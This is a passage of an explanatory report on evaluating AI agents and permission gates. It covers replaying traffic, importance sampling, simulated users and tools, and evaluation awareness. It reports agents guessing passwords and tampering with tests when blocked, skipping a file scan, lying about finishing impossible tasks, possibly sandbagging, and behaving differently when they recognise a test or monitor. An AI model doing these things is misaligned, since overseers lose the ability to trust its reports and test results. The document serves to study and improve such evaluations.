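The conversations caused smaller errors, but these may be harder to remove. People use a product differently when a new feature appears or the school year starts. In the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week with the same model than between one model and the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain part of this variation. Williams and colleagues sampled from long periods, and they now think the most recent weeks might have given better forecasts.

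The method also stops after one reply, so it cannot show how a user would react. In early experiments, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

The audit for unknown problems is harder to assess. Williams and colleagues found that it would have detected calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where the behaviour first appeared, but they established this afterwards and for only one fairly common behaviour. For GPT-5.4, they concluded that no new type of misbehaviour occurred more than about three times per 100,000 replies. This assumes that the audit detects every type that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations, which one past success is not enough to establish.

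### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) compiled WildChat by offering free ChatGPT access to people who agreed to have their conversations collected anonymously. It contains a million conversations, the latest from May 2024.

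Forecasts from 100,000 WildChat conversations were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models was better in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. This is a respectable result for free data that was about two years old.

Forecasts from public chat data are less accurate for agents' work than the averages suggest. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested five models and found a correlation of 0.65 between the forecasts and the real rates, with 95% of forecasts falling within a factor of 11 of the real rate. In the six categories most closely related to agents' work, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. About two thirds of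 the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Such conversations include few of the situations in which an agent with tools can go wrong.

WildChat may be more useful for ranking models. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 real user prompts from WildChat, then compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. For the 11 models in both rankings, the two agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs, so real and generated scenarios can lead to nearly the same ranking.

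One explanation for the agreement is that ordinary failures predict serious ones. Sheahan and Carroll also offer the more cautious explanation that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect everyday faults, such as not following instructions. In that case, we could infer little about serious misbehaviour from the agreement.

### Replaying traffic through a safety harness

None of the 20 categories is an error by a permission gate. The accuracy figures apply to replies from OpenAI's models in ChatGPT, so a developer can't use them to estimate a gate's miss rate. The sampling method is easier to apply to a gate, provided an earlier version of the product is already in use.

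In the simplest form of the test, the developer picks commands at random from the old version's log and gives the new gate each one with the conversation that preceded it. The gate only reads and judges, so the developer doesn't have to simulate any tools. This would give a good estimate of false blocks but not of misses, because ordinary traffic contains too few harmful commands. OpenAI used synthetic cases for Auto-review for this reason.

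The log also reflects the old agent and the old gate. A new model will propose different commands, and from then on the logged results won't match what it has done. If the old gate blocked a command early in a session, the log doesn't show what would have happened if the command had run. These problems are small when the developer changes only the gate. They grow when the new version has a new ability, such as making payments, because no old session shows how people would use it. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence that the method would still work if models' abilities suddenly expanded.

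A first-of-its-kind product has no log. Its developer can borrow sessions from a similar product, use a public collection such as SWE-chat, or run a small supervised trial. Zhang's two collections differ widely, which is a reason for caution with any of these sources.

### Disasters too rare to sample

Even perfectly representative traffic rarely contains a disaster. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a random sample of one million has about a 10% chance of including one. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000. But *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if more than a billion people use agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure can happen many times.

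Estimating the rate of a rare failure precisely takes even more runs than seeing the failure once. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that it takes about ten million runs to estimate a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate.

Testers can reduce this number by sampling dangerous cases more often than they occur and then correcting for it, a method called importance sampling. If a case has probability *p*(*x*) in real use and *q*(*x*) in the test, each failure counts with the weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*):

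estimated rate = (1/*n*) Σ *f*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

Here *f*(*x*) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A case that the test includes a hundred times too often gets a weight of 1/100. The estimate is unbiased as long as every case that could fail has some chance of being in the test.

Engineers have used the same idea for automated driving. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes how they simulate unusually aggressive traffic, count the crashes and use the weights to calculate a crash rate for normal traffic.

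Suppose 1% of an agent's commands touch a customer database, and the agent and gate together cause harm in one of every 1,000 of those commands and in none of the others. The overall rate of harm is 1 in 100,000. A random sample of 20,000 commands would include about 200 database commands and have an 82% chance of containing no failures. If the tester instead takes 10,000 database commands and 10,000 others, about ten failures should appear among the database commands. Weighting each group by its share of the agent's commands then gives an estimate of 0.01 × 10/10,000 + 0.99 × 0/10,000, or 1 in 100,000, which matches the true rate.

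The gain can be very large if failures are concentrated in a few kinds of cases. Kim and colleagues tested three language models on arithmetic problems with about 100,000 variants each. For one problem, 82% of a model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. They learned which values led to failures and sampled those more often, which took up to 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling.

Arithmetic suits the method unusually well, because every answer is easy to check and the researchers knew the probability of every variant. The search also needs some failures to learn from, and Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem that had produced too few. A developer whose gate has never failed would have the same problem.

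A model can also fail rarely on one particular prompt, because its output varies from run to run. Testers can then keep the prompt fixed and make harmful outputs more likely. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that, for most prompts, 1,000 samples chosen this way gave estimates close to those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Each estimate covers only the chosen prompt, so to get a failure rate for the product, the developer would still need to know how often users send prompts like it.

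A wrong guess about where the danger lies can make the estimate worse than one from a random sample. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, studied how to choose which of a classifier's decisions people should check. This is close to a gate developer's problem, since a gate classifies commands as acceptable or not. On a set of breast-cancer data, importance sampling based on a poor risk score was slightly less efficient than random sampling. When they divided the cases into groups and took a fixed number from each, the same score gave 1.65 times the efficiency of random sampling. On a set of handwritten digits, however, importance sampling did better without the grouping.

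Oversampling some cases also does little to rule out dangers in the rest. In the database example, the tester found no failures among 10,000 other commands. By the rule of three, their failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%, which is 30 times the estimated overall rate. A random sample of 20,000 commands without a failure would have given a smaller upper limit, 0.015%. The tester can rely on the estimate of 1 in 100,000 only if there is another reason to think the remaining commands are harmless, such as a sandbox that prevents them from deleting or sending anything.

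All of these corrections assume that each case has a fixed probability in real use, but attackers adapt to a defence, so a fixed set of attacks gives no stable rate.

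## Simulated users and tools compared with real ones

Even when a test scenario comes from real traffic, the logs don't contain a reply if the agent asks the user a question or calls a tool in a new way, so many tests have a language model generate one. Several studies from 2026 compared these simulated users and tools with real ones and found differences large enough to change an agent's score.

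### How a language model plays a customer or a tool

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used customer-service test with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. In each task, a language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent cannot see. One customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, prefers whatever saves the most money, and is "sad today, but very brief". The simulated customer sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls, and decides when the conversation is over.

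The tools are ordinary program code that reads and changes a small database, so the same call on the same data always has the same effect. A run passes if the database ends up exactly right and the agent's messages contain the required facts. To make this scoring possible, Yao and colleagues rewrote each instruction until it allowed only one correct outcome, which removed the unclear requests that are hardest for a permission gate to judge. The score can also miss a lack of consent. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can still pass if it breaks the shop's rules by returning an item without asking the customer to confirm.

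ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a language model to imitate the tools. The model reads the agent's call and writes a plausible reply, so a tester can include a dangerous tool without programming it. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), even the safest agent in ToolEmu failed 23.9% of the time, and 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified were valid real-world risks. Almost a third of the identified failures were therefore doubtful. The 68.8% figure covers only failures, so it doesn't measure how many passes were wrong.

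### People in place of the simulated customer

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in τ-bench, three for each of the 165 tasks. They then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent, GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with a simulated customer. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose models than with people.

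The simulated customers were easier to serve. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, and 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0%. Simulated customers tended to give names and order numbers at once. They also used less accusatory language than people and more often suggested another approach.

The researchers combined such differences into a User-Sim Index. If a behaviour occurs at rate *M* in the simulator and *H* in people, its score is

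2 × min(*M*, *H*)/(*M* + *H*) × 100

so GPT-4o's politeness scores 48. The index averages four groups of behaviours with two other scores, one for how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's, and one for how closely the agent's success rates match. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared one group of participants with another. The gap of 16.7 points breaks down as follows:

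| Part of the index | Best simulator | People | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 45.1 | 87.4 | 42% |
| Ratings of the agent | 74.3 | 97.4 | 23% |
| Asking for clarification | 74.5 | 88.0 | 14% |
| Information given | 86.6 | 97.9 | 11% |
| Reaction to errors | 87.6 | 93.5 | 6% |
| Agent's success rate | 88.1 | 91.9 | 4% |

Simulated users differ from real ones mostly in how they talk and how generously they rate the agent, so a simulated customer can sound quite unlike a person and still produce roughly the right success rate.

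To score the success rates, the researchers sorted the tasks into five ranges of difficulty, based on the agent's average success with all the simulators. They then calculated

calibration error = Σ *w*(*b*) × |*s*(sim, *b*) − *s*(people, *b*)|

where *w*(*b*) is the share of tasks in range *b*, and *s* is the agent's success rate there. Because the formula compares each range separately, an overestimate on easy tasks can't cancel an underestimate on hard ones. The error was 11.9 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9.6 for GPT-4o. Two groups of people differed by 8.1 points, so GPT-4o was almost as good a substitute for one group as another group would have been, at least for estimating success.

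Making the simulator more realistic proved difficult. On 50 tasks, the researchers gave GPT-5-mini a prompt based on their findings. Some of its behavior became more like people's, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

The participants were also partly stand-ins for real users, because they were crowd workers playing a role with none of their own money at stake. They rated as successful 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's automatic score counted as failures. Some of τ-bench's tasks and scoring rules contain known errors, which may explain part of the disagreement.

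### Errors in both directions

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. On the 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Two developers who chose different customer models could therefore report scores about 9 points apart for the same agent. Sonnet 4.5 may have seen the benchmark during training, so the higher score does not necessarily mean that it simulates customers better.

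The researchers then recruited about 340 people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks. To choose the tasks, they had run every retail task five times in simulation and taken three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five. The calibration formula was essentially the same as before, with these six success counts as the ranges.

For the American participants, the calibration error was 15.1 points. Comparing only the averages would have shown a difference of about 5 points, because the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with these participants and the simulated average was 50% by design. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded in simulation, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

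Part of this pattern would appear even with a perfect simulated customer. An agent that completes a task one time in five on average has a 33% chance of failing all five runs (0.8⁵), so it probably failed some of the "impossible" tasks by chance. Chance is a weaker explanation for the overestimate at the 60% level, because the agent's average over all the retail tasks was higher than 60%, but that level contains only three tasks.

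The errors also differed by dialect. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, so the simulated average of 50% was nearly exact for the first group but more than 10 points too high for the second. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Differences between countries were not statistically significant.

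All these conversations were in English. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which GPT-5's error rate on tool calls rose from 13.5% to 28.5% when the request was in Chinese. Models often understood such requests but copied Chinese words into fields that required English.

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users to find out what caused each failure. With people, the user was the main cause in 62.2% of cases and the agent in 24.5%. With simulated users, the figures were 40.0% and 48.9%. A developer who studied only simulated failures would spend too much effort on the agent's mistakes and too little on helping it deal with confused or incomplete requests.

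Both studies found simulated customers much more polite than people, but their results differ on the direction of the error. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that most simulators overstated the agent's performance, while Seshadri and colleagues also found large underestimates on the hardest tasks. The studies used different agents, tasks and measures of difficulty. An average over many simulators is less affected by chance than five runs with one model. The studies also differ on whether better prompts help. In Seshadri's study, asking simulated users to be less polite reduced the error for some groups. A developer therefore can't correct a simulated score by subtracting a fixed number of points.

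### Checking the measures of realism

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested the available measures for recognising a bad simulated user. They took real sessions in which people and agents had built things such as web apps and games, and replayed them with a simulated user. In ten variants, they deliberately gave the simulated user a fault, such as accepting broken work, pursuing a different goal or favouring one agent.

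Three published sets of measures each detected five or six of the ten faults. A behavioural index from Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study detected none, although its designers developed it for customer service rather than building projects. One set, VISTA, almost always gave higher scores to groups of simulated users told to approve broken work.

The researchers' measures detected all ten faults. The same team chose the faults and built the measures, so a fairer test would use faults chosen by someone else. Their comparison of overall behaviour missed simulated users who stopped too early. Ordinary simulated users wrote more messages than people did, so cutting their sessions short made them look more realistic.

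### Imitated tools in real coding sessions

A coding session can involve hundreds of tool calls that depend on files and services outside the conversation. The deployment simulation described earlier was least accurate where its software differed from the real product's, and Williams and colleagues therefore tested imitated tools on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. GPT-5.5 continued sessions that GPT-5.4 had begun, while GPT-5.4 invented the tools' replies. The researchers gave this tool simulator four aids:

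- the original session, so that an identical call could receive an identical reply, including any error message
- a copy of the codebase from the time of the session, in which it could actually run commands that needed no network
- a searchable database of earlier tool calls and replies
- read-only access to network services

A judge based on GPT-5.4 was then given the beginning of a session and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and had to choose the real one. It chose the simulated one in 11.6% of pairs when the simulator had no aids and in 49.5% when the simulator had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

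A simulator can reach that level and still get the rate of tool failures wrong. Suppose real tools fail in 1% of continuations, simulated tools never fail, and the two are otherwise indistinguishable. A perfect judge would recognise the real continuation in the 1% of pairs with a failure and guess in the rest. The simulated continuation would then pass for real in 49.5% of pairs, the same rate that Williams and colleagues measured. Leaving out these failures matters because, as they note, unexpected tool failures often lead a model to misbehave.

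A judge can also miss the same errors as the simulator, and here both were the same model. The same-model replay described earlier is a more direct test. With imitated tools, GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as it had in the real sessions, across the categories that Williams and colleagues tracked. This is better evidence than the judge's verdicts, but it does not cover a permission gate's errors. The aids also become less useful when a new model takes a very different path from the old one. Read-only access cannot show what would have happened if the agent had sent an email or changed a customer's record.

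### Wrong states and missing faults

When commands run in a copy of the codebase, the language model doesn't have to predict their effects, which language models do badly. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models by giving them the current state of a simulated system, a tool call and the tool's code, and having them predict the tool's reply and the new state. Every model predicted the state correctly at least 99% of the time on 100 calls that changed nothing, but on 300 calls that changed something, the best model was right 23% of the time and the worst 10%.

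Those figures somewhat exaggerate the danger, because a prediction counted as wrong if any field differed, even a timestamp that no model could have known, and because the models answered without extended reasoning. The errors would still be hard to notice. Among calls with at least three changes where the predicted state was wrong, four of the models still gave exactly the right reply 50% to 64% of the time. A simulated server might report that it had deleted a folder and then list the folder again ten steps later. A scorer that inspected the final state, as some of the tests described earlier do, would then record the wrong outcome.

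Tools written as ordinary code, like those in τ-bench, keep the state correct but rarely fail as real services do. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) added 22 kinds of problem, each based on a documented failure, to 199 simple tool-use tasks. They tested 21 models, mostly small open ones. Typing errors and rewordings lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. A timeout or another error on the first tool call lowered it by about 30 points, and misleading tool names or descriptions lowered it by about 40. Larger models were not reliably more robust.

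Every test of runtime errors contained an error, so the 30-point drop is the accuracy an agent loses when an error occurs, rather than an estimate of the loss in ordinary use. The benchmark also measured correct tool calls rather than harm, and an agent that gives up after a timeout is unhelpful but safe.

Other agents look for a way around the obstacle. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), blocked coding agents sometimes tried to guess administrator passwords or tamper with the tests, but only after ordinary fixes had failed. Giving them a way to report that they were stuck prevented most of this. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) similarly reports that agents operating a computer often forced a task through instead of asking the user for help.

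### Effects on a test of a safety harness

None of these experiments measured a safety harness's error rate with both simulated and real users or tools, so the effects described here are inferences.

A cooperative simulated user states clearly what the agent may do, so a test may contain too few cases of ambiguous permission. The invented gate described earlier misses 2% of oversteps after a precise request and 30% after a vague one. It stayed within its 5% limit when one request in ten was vague, but if 40% of real requests are vague, it misses 13.2%. The test would probably understate false blocks too, because vague requests may also lead the gate to refuse harmless actions.

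A user can also ask for the wrong thing. For example, someone who confuses two servers may clearly authorise deleting the one they need. A simulated user that follows its instructions precisely will seldom make that mistake, and a gate that checks only whether the user agreed would not catch it.

A simulated user that also answers approval requests could make the harness look safer than it is by reading every request more carefully than a tired employee would. It could also make the harness look worse than it is by accepting almost anything, like the users with the planted fault. Some of the published measures of realism would not reveal this excessive acceptance.

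If the tools in a test never fail, the agent has little reason to try a risky workaround, and the gate is never tested on one. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) gives the example of an agent that should scan a file before uploading it. If the scanner is unavailable, the agent may upload the file anyway. Suppose the scanner fails in 1% of sessions and the agent skips the scan in a tenth of those. Then one in every 1,000 sessions would contain an unscanned upload, but a test with a perfectly reliable scanner would contain none. The gate might also miss these uploads, because the upload command looks normal. To catch them, it would have to check whether the scan had taken place.

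Testers can add such faults to the simulation. If they make the scanner fail in half of the test sessions, they can estimate how often the agent skips the scan and how often the gate detects this. They can then weight the result by the real scanner's failure rate, which they should be able to get from its logs even before the agent is released.

### When a simulator is the better choice

Simulated users are much faster than people. Seshadri's participants needed 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks. At that rate, 800 sessions would take well over 100 hours of participants' time, and the developer would have to repeat the test for every new version of the gate.

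A simulator can also repeat the same situation exactly, which lets a tester measure an agent's consistency. In τ-bench, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its average chance of completing the same task eight times in a row was about 25%. With human customers, it would have been harder to tell how much of the variation came from the agent.

Some tests are too dangerous to run on live systems. An unreleased agent with real access could leak data or damage files during the test, and Williams and colleagues point out that this would defeat the purpose of testing before release. In a simulation, testers can make a backup server fail in the middle of a deletion as many times as they want.

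As a compromise, Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest that developers use simulators to compare agents broadly, then have people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. Developers should report whether the ranking and the main conclusions stay the same. For a permission gate, the smaller set should include many vague requests, and participants should word the requests themselves, because a script would remove the ambiguity the test is meant to measure.

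## Agents that recognise a test

A simulated customer who is always polite or a simulated server that never fails makes a test less realistic, and can also reveal to the agent that it is being tested. If the agent then behaves differently, its score may not predict how it will behave in real use. Regulators had the same problem with diesel cars that detected emissions tests and polluted less during them than on the road.

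Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test. According to a notice the US Environmental Protection Agency issued in September 2015, the software identified the test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. The emission controls worked fully in the laboratory, but the software made them less effective on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University had already measured two of the models on the road with portable instruments. They reported in 2014 that both models met the US limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory, but that on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times.

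An important difference from AI is that Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat, whereas a language model can learn in training what tests look like without anyone writing such a rule. When it recognises a test, it may behave better, worse or the same. Because it relies on context to identify tests, it can also miss one or mistake a real request for one.

### Recognition, mentions and behaviour

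Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes two ways to measure it. Testers can ask a model to distinguish test sessions from real ones, or search its reasoning and output for unprompted mentions of a test. Neither method shows whether recognising the test changed the model's behaviour, and recognition biases a result only if it does.

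From one model to the next, the rate of detecting tests when asked can rise while the rate of mentioning them unprompted falls. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites the UK AI Security Institute's results for two Anthropic models. When asked after a session, Claude Opus 4.6 detected tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But its rate of unprompted mentions was 2.3%, down from 11.0%. A developer who counted only unprompted mentions would have concluded that awareness had fallen sharply.

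A simple formula shows when awareness matters. Let *t* be the share of test sessions in which an agent believes it is in a test, and *u* the share of real sessions in which it wrongly believes this. If it oversteps at rate *a* when it believes it is in a test and at rate *b* otherwise, then

real rate − test rate = (*t* − *u*) × (*b* − *a*)

Suppose the agent recognises 90% of test sessions and mistakes 5% of real sessions for tests. Suppose also that it oversteps in 1% of sessions when it suspects a test and 3% when it doesn't. It will overstep in 1.2% of test sessions and 2.9% of real ones. The two rates would be equal if either the suspicion had no effect on its behaviour or it suspected a test equally often in both settings.

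### How often GPT-5.2 recognised tests

Williams and colleagues measured awareness in GPT-5.2 on real conversations, on conventional tests, and on replayed conversations, in which the model writes a new reply to a real user's message. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test. Other monitors searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. They also searched for reasoning about the oversight process, such as how someone might grade or monitor the answer, and judged how strongly this reasoning had influenced the model's decisions:

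| Source of transcripts | Labelled as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Reasons about oversight | Average influence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% | 0.08 |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% | 0.05 |
| Tests of scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% | 50.5 |
| Tests of cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% | 72.7 |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% | 9.5 |
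| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.5% | 0% | 16.9% | 6.5 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% | 0.25 |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (research problems) | 98.9% | 0% | 0.8% | 0.5 |

The detector labelled 98.9% to 100% of the conventional tests as tests, apparently because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". It also labelled 5.4% of the real conversations as tests, but some of these came from users who were informally testing the model, so not all of them were plain mistakes.

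The detector's rates measure what GPT-5.2 can recognise when asked, which may differ from what it recognised while it worked. The detector also had the whole transcript, whereas an agent has to act before the session is over. These rates are therefore only a rough guide to *t* and *u* in the formula.

The 26.8% rate for scheming tests comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model could sabotage safety research. This test supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 transcripts, and the model mentioned an alignment test in 43.7% of those 6,000. Across the other 14 scheming tests the rate was below 2%, and in eight of them it was zero. An average over a set of tests can hide large differences in how artificial each one seems.

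The replayed conversations seemed about as natural as real ones. In the formula, *t* and *u* would be nearly equal, so awareness of the test could hardly bias the result. But the figures come from chat conversations, so they don't show that a coding agent with imitated tools would be as unlikely to suspect a test.

### A good result from a recognised test

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly on a test. It gave the model a reason to score below 50%, since a high score could lead the developer to remove the capability or block the model's release. According to OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5, the model still answered 99.6% of the questions correctly, but its reasoning in 52% of these samples showed moderate or strong signs that it recognised an alignment test. None of the samples from the version without the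 incentive showed such signs.

OpenAI reads this as little evidence of deliberate underperformance, but also as a reason for caution. Two explanations fit the data equally well. GPT-5.5 may have no tendency to hide its abilities, or it may have recognised the test and given the expected answers. The difference between 52% and zero suggests that the incentive revealed the test. This is harder to fix than a suspicious file name, because the test has to include an incentive to measure how the model responds to it.

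GPT-5.5 did not behave well in all of Apollo's tests, though. When given an impossible programming task, it lied about completing it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4.

### Experiments that changed awareness

To find out whether awareness of a test affects a model's behaviour, researchers have to change the awareness and measure the behaviour. One method is steering, which strengthens or weakens a pattern in the model's internal activity that is associated with a concept. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6. Suppressing one pattern associated with tests reduced mentions of testing and led to "moderate increases in misaligned behavior". Steering with random patterns had much smaller effects, so the increase was probably not just damage from steering. The steered model misbehaved more often than unsteered Opus 4.5 but less often than unsteered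 Sonnet 4.5. The comparison with Opus 4.5 is uneven, because that model might also have behaved worse if steered.

In other experiments, the direction of the effect depended on what the model thought the test was for. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* (2026) tested the open model Qwen3-32B on requests from a set of safety tests. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described a test of its limits. The researchers then inserted such thoughts into reasoning that had not mentioned a test, and 10 of 11 insertions changed compliance in the predicted direction. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models may carry out a harmful task because they consider it hypothetical, which makes them look more dangerous than they are.

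Donnelly and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing mentions of a test had at most a small effect on the answers of open reasoning models. But a model can also behave differently without mentioning a test. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to write code in a slightly different style during tests. After they removed every detected mention of testing from the reasoning, a difference of 7.0 percentage points between test and real use remained in the main model, and 65.3 points in a smaller one. Because the training created these differences, they show that a model can adapt to a test without mentioning it, but not how common this is in ordinary models.

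These results don't give developers a standard correction for awareness, because both its size and its direction vary with the model and the test.

### Ordinary tasks and deliberate misbehaviour

Some of the evidence suggests that awareness of being tested is a minor bias in ordinary tasks. GPT-5.2's mathematics tests were almost always recognisable as tests, but its reasoning about oversight was judged to have almost no influence on its decisions in them. An agent that deletes the wrong folder because it misunderstood a vague request isn't hiding anything, and knowing about the test would not have told it which folder the user meant. The bias may be larger for coding agents, since GPT-5.2 reasoned about oversight in 29.1% of the SWE-Bench runs. An agent that expects a hidden check may also read a request more carefully.

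Tests of deliberate misbehaviour are more vulnerable, because an agent that wanted to deceive its developers would have reason to behave well whenever it suspected a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model mentioned testing so often. Ivanov identifies the evaluator as Apollo and the model as Opus 4.6. In its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) warned that much better behaviour in future models could make it more concerned, because the models might have learned to evade detection.

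If a bad test result is worrying and a good one may be too, no test result can reassure anyone. METR's position is reasonable only if other evidence could reduce the concern, and METR does credit OpenAI with monitoring its internal use of models and sharing the incidents it found.

Bad results in a recognised test are also open to dispute. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes how Meta's model Muse Spark called Apollo's scenarios "classic alignment honeypots" and took covert actions. One explanation is that recognising a test doesn't make a model behave well. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) supports another explanation, that models sometimes act out the misbehaviour they think researchers want to see. In one open model, strengthening patterns associated with flattery raised test awareness about as much as strengthening patterns associated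 with scheming. That links test awareness to flattery, but doesn't show that a model misbehaved in a particular test to please researchers.

The two views are compatible because they concern different tests. For a permission gate, an agent's awareness that it is being tested should matter least for honest mistakes, somewhat more for overeager actions, and most when the agent pursues its own goals.

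### Effects on each part of a safety harness

The verdict of a fixed rule depends only on the command and the settings, so it can't recognise a test unless someone has programmed the signs of one into it, as Volkswagen's engineers did with their software. A developer can rule this out by reading the harness's rules and settings. The same applies to the sandbox.

The agent can recognise a test, and this affects how many harmful actions it proposes and of which kinds. A more cautious agent makes the whole harness look safer, and it can also change the gate's miss rate. If it avoids obviously harmful commands but still makes subtle mistakes, the gate gets harder cases and may look worse than it is. An agent that treats the scenario as a game may instead propose reckless commands it would never try in real use. This exaggerates the number of attempts, but the gate may catch them more easily.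 Planted commands avoid these problems because the tester chooses them.

An agent's caution can also come from a belief that someone is watching, whether or not it suspects a test. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) gives an example from an early version of o3. The model was told not to use code for a calculation, reasoned that a monitor would see if it did, and decided to comply. This kind of caution could carry over to a product with a permission gate if the agent still believes the gate is there, but might not extend to actions the agent thinks nobody will review.

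A reviewing model may also recognise a test. When asked, the GPT-5.2 detector could do this almost perfectly from a transcript alone. Nobody asks a gate that question, and these experiments did not measure gates, so any effect on a gate's verdicts is an inference. A reviewer that suspects a test might block more, which would lower its miss rate in the test, or it might treat the scenario as a harmless exercise and approve more. Anthropic's gate has fewer cues than the detector because it sees only part of the session, but an invented user's messages could still reveal the test.

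The harmless twins in the invented test plan would help detect some of these effects. If a reviewer blocks everything that looks like a test, it will also block many of the twins, and its false-positive rate will rise. But if it judges more carefully in a test, it will do better on both halves of each pair, and comparing the twins won't expose the difference. People who approve actions during a study can have the same bias, since they know they are being studied and may read more carefully than at work.

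### Checks for awareness

Searching the agent's reasoning for mentions of testing takes little effort, but only a positive finding is informative. According to Forkast, Apollo made this point about GPT-5.6 Sol, which mentioned testing less often than its predecessor. The model may have been less aware that it was being tested, or its awareness may have been harder to detect.

Looking inside a model does not yet reliably show whether it has recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a "§" symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test, while keeping any mention of testing out of its reasoning. They then tried three families of methods for predicting the symbol from the model's internal activity, and none was reliable. The cues that marked a test were obvious in this experiment, so recognition would probably be harder to detect when the cues are subtler.

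A developer can learn more by changing the cues and measuring behaviour. To test a gate, the developer could plant the same 400 harmful commands in synthetic sessions and in real past sessions. If the gate misses 3% in the synthetic sessions and 8% in the real ones, the difference is too large to be chance, but it might have a cause other than the cues, such as longer or vaguer conversations. The developer can check by removing suspicious details from the synthetic sessions, such as an implausible company name, without changing the request or the command. If the miss rate rises towards 8%, those details were probably helping the gate catch the commands.

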